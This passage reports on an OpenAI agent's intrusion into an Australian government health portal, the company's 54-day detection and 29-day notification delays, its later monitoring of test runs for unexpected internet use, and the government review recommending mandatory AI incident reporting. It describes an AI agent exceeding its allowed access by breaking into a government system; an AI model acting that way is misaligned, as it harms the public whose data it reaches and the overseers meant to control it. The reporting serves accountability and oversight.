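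OpenAI had kept enough information to reconstruct the intrusion but took 54 days to find it, in a review of billions of past agent runs. By October, the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in unexpected ways. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. Although this is only one case, reported by the company itself, it supports checking records as they arrive.

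OpenAI then took another 29 days after its discovery to email the agency. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later said it would have been better to warn the agency with partial information. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which the agency's security team checked once a day, so nobody read it for almost 36 hours. An organisation that runs agents should know whom to call at the services it uses, and those services should have someone ready to take the call.

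A government review has since made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an unsigned blog post, quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. A reporting deadline could shorten the 29 days, but it would not affect the 54 days before OpenAI noticed unless the law also required developers to check their logs.

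The prime minister said in September that investigators would examine why government systems failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The published recommendations and the documents tabled in November do not explain the failure. The government has not released the review's full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister cited national security as the reason.
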